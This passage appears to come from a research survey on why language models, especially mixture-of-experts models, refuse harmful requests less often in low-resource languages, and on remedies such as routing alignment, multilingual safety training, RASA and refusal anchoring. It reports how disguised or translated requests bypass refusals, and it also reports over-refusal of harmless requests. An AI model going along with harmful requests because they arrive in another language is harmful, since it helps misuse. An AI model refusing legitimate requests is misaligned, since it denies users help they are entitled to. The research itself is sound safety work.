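Steering closed most of the refusal gap in Gemma. In Llama, the classifier made refusal worse until it received examples in the target language, which suggests that the right threshold differs between languages.

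The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier classified a harmful request as harmless. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier was right and steering had added the harm direction. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier recognised 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52% of all harmful requests after steering. A strong harm signal is therefore not always enough to produce a refusal, even in a model without a router.

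The researchers sorted answers only into refusals and non-refusals, so unclear answers may account for many of the missing refusals. Unclear answers did account for many of them when Dahir tested versions of the same three models in Somali.

The results from dense models show that a refusal gap can arise without misrouting, and that much of it can come from a harm signal that is too weak or not used properly. Routing could still add to the gap in MoE models. Lai and colleagues found that disguising requests lowered refusals by 48.4 points in the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so its smaller drop may have little to do with the lack of a router.

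### Limits of a shared refusal direction

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal direction learned in one safety-trained language works in others. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after she added the English refusal direction. The separation score measures how distinct the model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests are; higher is better.

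| Language | Complied before, in percent | Complied after, in percent | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 25 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92 | 43 | 0.065 |

The direction learned from English had a strong effect in Belarusian, but the model still complied with over 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions learned from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably influence refusal in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The English direction may work well in Belarusian because Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more training text.

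The harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model may not have understood them well enough to recognise harm. The harm signal may also appear at a different depth than in English. The Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one in the layer Ivanova used, but the two were more similar several layers later. The Tajik and English directions were most similar in earlier layers. Testing a single layer can therefore underestimate what languages share.

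This may help explain why Oppong and colleagues found that four African languages usually retain less than 10% of the English harm signal. Their main results come from layer 16 and use a direction learned from English alone. Aziz and colleagues used ten languages and chose the layer where the direction affected refusal most. The studies also used different prompts. Both tested versions of the same Qwen and Llama models in Swahili and Amharic, so the languages and models alone cannot explain why their results differ so much.

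### Missing safety training

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse, so a model may simply have been trained on too few examples of refusal in other languages. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, report that models fine-tuned on instructions in low-resource languages tend to give more unsafe answers than those fine-tuned in high-resource languages. Moving parts of an English safety-tuned model into the low-resource models reduced harmful answers without further training and preserved general performance.

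Training can also make languages share more of the components that support refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies individual neurons that support refusal in each language, some of which also support it in English. Its training method changes only the English safety neurons and encourages the model to use more of them in other languages. Refusal can therefore depend on a few neurons as well as on a few experts.

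In an MoE model, misrouting can be hard to distinguish from missing safety training. The model might fail to refuse a harmful Swahili request because the request doesn't reach the experts trained to refuse, or because it reaches experts that could have learned to refuse but weren't trained on Swahili examples. Routing looks the same in both cases, but sending the request to other experts would help much more in the first case.

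### Poor comprehension

A model that understands little of a request cannot reliably refuse it for the right reason. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba. In Amharic, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals in these languages were almost unrelated to whether the request was harmful.

But poor comprehension cannot explain every failure. Oppong and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral understood a harmful request and helped with it in fluent Swahili. The closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested also understood most requests in low-resource languages but gave harmful answers more often than in English. Poor comprehension probably explains more of the failures in small models and in the languages with the least training text.

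### Fragmented words and sycophancy

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which might split words so finely that the model fails to detect what makes a request harmful. The evidence comes mainly from research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six dense models in 38 languages. They gave each model a user's opinion and two prepared replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model assigned a higher probability per token. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this was the agreeing reply. The last column covers Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which Shah and colleagues describe as virtually absent from standard instruction training.

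| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Virtually absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

In Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose strongly with fertility. In Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently, sycophancy was about equally low in high-resource languages and in the low-resource group, which is mostly Indian languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence that safety depends on the vocabulary. But the developers of these two models also trained them on more text in those languages, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text.

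The measure may also reflect poor comprehension. A model choosing between the replies at random would pick the agreeing one 50% of the time, and most of the rates move toward 50% as training text becomes scarcer. Some rates for dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao exceeded 70%, which random choice cannot explain. However, the agreeing reply in the paper's examples repeats many of the user's words, and a model that understands little might assign that reply a higher probability for this reason alone.

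The type of topic made little difference. On neutral topics such as diet, Qwen's sycophancy was 18.2 points higher in the five languages with the least training than in the high-resource languages. On dangerous topics, it was 19.8 points higher. This looks more like a general loss of ability than the failure of a separate safety mechanism.

Kompella and Mahajan found that Sarvam-30B answered some harmful requests in Indian languages, even though its tokenization premiums for those languages are low. This suggests that a refusal gap can occur even when the tokenizer does not split words into many pieces. Kompella and Mahajan do not report Sarvam-30B's refusal rates by language, so its gap could be smaller than that of models with less efficient tokenizers.

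### Tests that would single out routing

The most direct test would change only which experts run. Researchers could choose harmful requests that Qwen3-30B-A3B refuses in English but answers in Swahili, and keep only those whose Swahili version it can summarise correctly. They could then route the Swahili versions toward the experts used for the English ones, much as Bandarkar and colleagues did for mathematics. Misrouting would be a likely cause if the model then refused the harmful requests but not similar harmless ones, and random routing changes of the same size had no such effect.

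A complementary test would repeat Kompella and Mahajan's harm-signal steering while keeping the original choice of experts fixed. If the missing refusals still returned, the model would not need different experts to refuse in those languages. If they returned only when the choice of experts could change, the harm signal would be restoring them through the routing.

Researchers could also use Liang and colleagues' method for checking safety training. They would train an MoE model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili, then restore its original routing. If the improvement vanished, the training would have worked by redirecting Swahili requests to other experts. This would show that better routing can reduce the gap, but not that poor routing caused it.

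Comparing the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-14B would be easier, because the two match closely in training data and general knowledge. If their refusal gaps were similar, routing would probably not explain much of the MoE model's gap. A larger gap in the MoE model would be consistent with misrouting, but it could also come from differences in how Qwen trained the two models to follow instructions.

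## Remedies and what they cost

Training on translated text can make MoE models much more accurate in weaker languages, and correcting the routing at the same time improves accuracy slightly more. Safety training in several languages can restore refusals, but some methods also make models refuse harmless requests. None of the methods below has clearly improved both accuracy and refusals in the same study.

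### Repairing the tokenizer

Developers can best lower a tokenization premium before training, when they choose the vocabulary. For models that are already trained, Churchill and Skiena tested a fix that needs no further training. In 12 low-resource languages, they added a token for each character that the old tokenizer had split into several pieces.

Each new token needs an input vector that the model will treat like the old pieces. Churchill and Skiena ran the pieces through Llama 3.2 1B to a chosen layer, averaged the resulting vectors, and estimated which single input vector would produce the same average at that layer. In one version, they found existing tokens with similar internal vectors and averaged their input vectors, giving the closest ones the most weight.

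The original and shortened sentences often produced similar vectors in the model's last layer, which is encouraging but does not show that answers stay equally accurate. The method also assumes the model has already learned something from text in the language. The possible reduction in tokens is limited too, because a three-byte character takes at most three tokens, so single-character tokens can remove at most two thirds of the total. Shan's premium on Llama 3 could therefore fall from 15.1 to about 5 at best.

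Llama 3.2 1B is a dense model, so it has no router. In an MoE model, the repair would reduce the router's choices from up to three per letter to one, but that choice would depend on a vector that did not occur in its training.

Other designs have no fixed vocabulary. In the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), as Churchill and Skiena describe it, a small model reads the text byte by byte and starts a new "patch" wherever the next byte is hard to predict. The main model then processes patches instead of tokens. This removes the vocabulary's bias toward English but may not equalise computation. A small model trained on little Shan will probably find Shan bytes harder to predict and so divide the text into more patches.

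Fewer tokens do not guarantee better results either, as Meister and colleagues' experiment with Tamil showed.

### Aligning routing with English

Steering the router at run time closes only a small part of the accuracy gap. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SARA*, instead trained the model to route low-resource text as it routes the English version. They collected exam questions and mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B answers correctly in English. GPT-5 mini translated the questions and answers into Hindi, Nepali, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, which gave 14,000 examples per language. For each English example, the team recorded the router's average weights in every layer. Training on the translations then minimises

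$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{LB}} L_{\text{LB}} + \lambda_{\text{JS}} L_{\text{JS}}, \qquad L_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \text{JSD}\left(q^{(l)}_{\text{en}}, q^{(l)}_{\text{target}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $L_{\text{LB}}$ is the load-balancing loss. $L_{\text{JS}}$ measures how far the translation's routing diverges from the recorded English routing, averaged over a set $M$ of middle layers (7 to 34 in Qwen3). Dong and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{JS}}$ to 1.5. The table compares the result with plain fine-tuning on the same translations. Figures are percentages, and the averages include English.

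| Test | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU (exam questions), average | 59.3 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Global-MMLU, Swahili | 23.7 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Belebele, average | 78.3 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| MGSM, average | 79.2 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| MGSM, Telugu | 77.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |

Plain fine-tuning accounts for 93% of the improvement on Global-MMLU. Some of that improvement may come only from learning the answer format. The test required the final answer in a marked box, and the original model may often have left the box out. Its Swahili score was below the 25% expected from guessing, although it solved 48.4% of the Swahili mathematics problems.

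SARA's advantage over plain fine-tuning was statistically significant only for Qwen3 on Global-MMLU (p = 0.0096). Dong and colleagues call their tests one-tailed, but the p-values match two-tailed tests. Halving them to make them one-tailed would also make Phi-3.5-MoE's 1.2-point gain on Global-MMLU significant. The gains on Belebele and MGSM would still not be significant.

English's Global-MMLU score rose from 79.7% to 82.5% after the alignment. The study did not test languages outside the training set, so the effect on them is unknown. Dong and colleagues also warn that making other languages follow English routing could suppress culture-specific knowledge.

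The choice of layers mattered more than the alignment itself. Aligning all layers gave a Global-MMLU average of 67.4%, lower than with no alignment. This fits the masking results, in which the outer layers needed language-specific experts. Using Swahili instead of English as the reference language gave 67.9%.

Deng and colleagues got a larger gain from a more selective method. They aligned the routing only on problems the model solved in English but not in the target language, and only for eight task-specialised experts in each middle layer. Across three older MoE models, three tasks and six languages, accuracy averaged 2.4 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. For Bengali mathematics on Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy was 29.5% without alignment, 32.9% with alignment in the middle layers and 30.2% with alignment in every layer.

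Languages other than English can also serve as the reference for alignment. Japanese mathematics scores on DeepSeek-V2-Lite rose by 3.1 points with English as the reference, 1.7 with Chinese and 1.2 with Spanish. A model seems to need some basic command of the target language, since OLMoE solved 2.2% of the Bengali problems with or without the alignment. The main results cover only the language each model trained on, so they do not measure losses in other languages.

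### Training selected experts

Another approach is to train only the experts that a language already uses. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) describes RISE, which identifies those experts from the routing and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If other languages rarely use the same experts, the training should hardly affect those languages. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, RISE scored 0.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning and 1.7 points lower than their own method.

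But some languages share experts. Bengali depends on some of the early experts that Chen and colleagues labelled exclusive to Swahili, so training those experts on Swahili could also change how the model handles Bengali.

Khandelwal and colleagues adapted their seven-language version of OLMoE to six other languages, including Catalan, Estonian and Marathi, using about 300 million tokens for each. They changed only the last two layers. In each, they trained the routers, the experts that favour a related larger language (Spanish for Catalan, for example) and the five experts that all languages use most. The table gives the average score on a grammar test in the six new languages.

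| What they trained | Average score, in percent |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9 |
| Random experts | 73.8 |
| Language-specific experts | 78.7 |
| A larger set of language-specific experts | 77.7 |
| Language-specific and shared experts | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| The whole model | 89.7 |

Adding shared experts helped much more than adding further language-specific ones. The combined method updates less than 2% of the parameters and uses about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train the whole model, but it achieves only about half the gain. On Belebele's reading questions, all versions scored close to chance.

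Khandelwal and colleagues report that selective training largely preserves the seven older languages. In a longer test on 800 million tokens, that was true of five of the six runs. The older languages lost an average of 0.5 points on the grammar test, compared with 1.4 points when the team trained the whole model. In the sixth run, on Marathi, the older languages lost 12.4 points on average, and Russian fell from 96.0% to 71.1%. They lost only 1.8 points when the team trained the whole model on Marathi.

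A likely reason is that few experts in the last two layers clearly favour Hindi, the related language that the team used to choose experts for Marathi. More of the training would then have changed experts that all languages share.

### Adding experts for new languages

Developers can also protect a model's existing languages by leaving the original network unchanged and adding experts. In *MoE-LPR*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues turned the dense model Qwen1.5-1.8B into an MoE model. In each layer, they froze the original feed-forward network as one expert and added five trainable copies. The router picks two of the six experts for each token. They trained the new experts and the router on 24 billion tokens of Greek, Hungarian and Turkish.

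After this stage, the router had no practice with the old languages and often sent them to the wrong experts. A second stage trained only the router, on a small sample that included English, Chinese and Spanish. To the usual loss it adds a term that rewards sending old-language tokens to the frozen expert:

$$L_{\text{LPR}} = - \sum_{t \in \text{old}} \ln G_0(t)$$

$G_0(t)$ is the router's weight on the frozen expert for token $t$. A weight of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a weight of 0.9 adds 0.11. The next table gives averages over five tests.

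| Model | Three new languages | Three old languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.4 | 54.0 |
| Training of the whole dense model | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| MoE-LPR without the second stage | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| MoE-LPR | 45.1 | 52.1 |

The second stage changed only the router, so the rise from 47.1 to 52.1 is good evidence that misrouting alone can lower accuracy. But this router had just trained on billions of tokens with no text in the old languages. Misrouting is probably milder in a model trained on all its languages together.

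The old languages still lost about two points overall, and nearly five on Belebele. The model also grew from 1.8 billion to 5.8 billion parameters and uses 2.6 billion per token, about 44% more than before. Zhou and colleagues note that adding more experts would not further increase the computation per token, because the router would still pick two.

### Shared or separate experts

SARA pushes languages toward the same experts, while RISE and MoE-LPR give them their own. These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because sharing experts helps in the middle layers, and languages need their own experts mainly in the outer layers.

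Sharing experts is still risky because training for one language changes experts that other languages depend on, as the Marathi run shows. Separate experts limit the damage but take more memory. MoE-LPR stores an extra 4 billion parameters for three languages, and 30 languages would need 40 billion if the requirement grew in proportion. Anyone who later deleted experts to save memory would need calibration text in each language. Without it, they might delete the experts that the training had improved.

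A sensible combination would align the middle layers and train a language's own experts in the outer layers, but none of these studies tested it.

### Safety training in several languages

Developers could restore refusals more directly by training on harmful requests in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the training teaches the model to prefer the refusal. To see the effect clearly, they started from versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had already removed the tendency to refuse. The table shows how the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer varied with the languages in the training data.

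| Model and test languages | Before training | English only | All except English | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, six high-resource | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 8B, six lower-resource | 59.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 70B, six high-resource | 67.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70B, six lower-resource | 68.7 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. The results for the larger model support this, especially in Slovenian, where 19.8% of requests still got a harmful answer. But the smaller model did better in the lower-resource languages after training on English alone than after training on all 12. The comparison also varies the amount of training data along with the number of languages, because the 12-language set has 12 times as many examples as the English one.

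The training and test requests cover the same categories of crime and styles of attack, so the low rates may not hold for unfamiliar requests. The languages in the lower-resource group, such as Polish and Latvian, have far more text than Yoruba or Somali. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that multilingual training did not lower scores on Global MMLU, but that test would not reveal over-refusal, and they graded their own harmless prompts only for language quality.

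*MPO* (2025) introduces a method that enforces consistency between languages instead of training each one separately. It uses the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. If the gap is 4 in English and 1 in Swahili, training pushes the Swahili gap toward 4. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the method improved safety more than existing methods did and preserved general ability in several languages. Its main limitation is that any weakness in the English safety training carries over to the other languages.

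English safety training may also miss harms specific to a region. To cover them, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replaced the harmful words in English requests with blanks and translated the resulting templates. They then filled the blanks in three ways, with something harmful, something harmful from the local culture or something harmless. A template about taking a substance across a border could mention an illegal drug in one version and a prescribed medicine in another. The harmless versions train the model not to refuse a request just because it is worded like a harmful one.

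Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal in several languages. They also used the data to test finished models in 60 languages. The MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful help with only 0.4% of translated requests, but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful help just as rarely while refusing only 3.5% of harmless requests, so low harm does not require high over-refusal. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful help with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones.

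The over-refusal rates may be overestimated, because native or fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked a request as harmless.

### Routing-aware safety training

Ordinary safety training tends to route harmful requests around unsafe experts, so Liang and colleagues designed RASA to correct those experts. RASA compares plain harmful requests that the model refuses with disguised versions that it answers, and finds the experts that run more often on the disguised ones. It trains these experts to refuse while the router stays fixed. Then it freezes the experts and trains the router to send disguised requests along the same paths as plain ones.

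Restoring OLMoE's original routing reduced the share of harmless responses to disguised requests by 4 to 6 percentage points after RASA, compared with 38 to 46 points after ordinary safety training. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, training against three kinds of disguise raised the share of harmless responses from 4–9% to 100%. General scores changed little, with mathematics accuracy falling from 94% to 92%.

Qwen3's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless but sensitive questions it refuses, rose from 5% to 24%. Liang and colleagues consider this modest next to ordinary safety training, which raised the rate to between 50% and 97% in their comparison. But a model that refuses about a quarter of these questions is noticeably less useful.

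The main results are only for English requests. Researchers could adapt the method by pairing an English request that the model refuses with a Swahili translation that it answers. This would work only if the model already understood the Swahili version.

### Refusal anchoring

Where no safety data exists, developers can try to strengthen refusal while the model runs. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, calculated a refusal direction $v$ from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. In one layer, the method then raises the model's vector $h$ to at least a chosen level along that direction:

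$$h' = h + \max(0, \; \alpha - h \cdot v) \, v$$

If $\alpha$ is 8 and the vector already measures 3 along $v$, the method adds 5. If the vector measures 10, the method leaves it unchanged. The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model, refused at the strongest setting.

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
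| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Results for Igala and Igbo improved a lot, with modest harm to legitimate use. In Hausa and Swahili, the model refused harmful and harmless requests almost equally often, so it had hardly learned to distinguish them. At this setting, the harm to legitimate use on Qwen was under 8% only in Igala and Arabic, although Faruna gives that figure for Qwen as a whole. Results for Arabic got worse on all four models in the main tests, and Faruna advises against using the method for it.

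Llama-3-8B refused every harmless request in several languages. Llama-3.1-70B refused nearly all harmful requests in four African languages, but Faruna did not measure how often it refused harmless ones, so the model may have refused almost everything. In the smaller models, many apparent refusals were statements that the model did not understand the language.

The method applies the same minimum to every request, harmful or not. Aziz and colleagues' classifier-guided steering avoids this. It raised over-refusal only modestly on a version of the same Qwen model, but it needs some examples in the target language.

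### Effects on both accuracy and refusals

The studies of SARA, selective expert training and MoE-LPR measured accuracy but not refusals. The safety studies measured general ability mainly to check whether it had declined. Qwen3's MMLU score rose from 74% to 81% after RASA, but Liang and colleagues do not consider this a real gain in ability, because they did not train on general material. The evidence therefore shows only that refusals can improve without a large loss of accuracy.

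Better comprehension of a language could change refusals in either direction. Fine-tuning on exam questions might also weaken a model's safety training.

Researchers could use Dong and colleagues' models to test whether better routing helps a model refuse harmful requests. The SARA version of Qwen3 and the plain fine-tuned version learned from the same translations and differ only in the routing term. Researchers could give both versions harmful and harmless requests in Swahili and Telugu. If the SARA version refused more of the harmful requests and no more of the harmless ones, better routing would be the likely reason.
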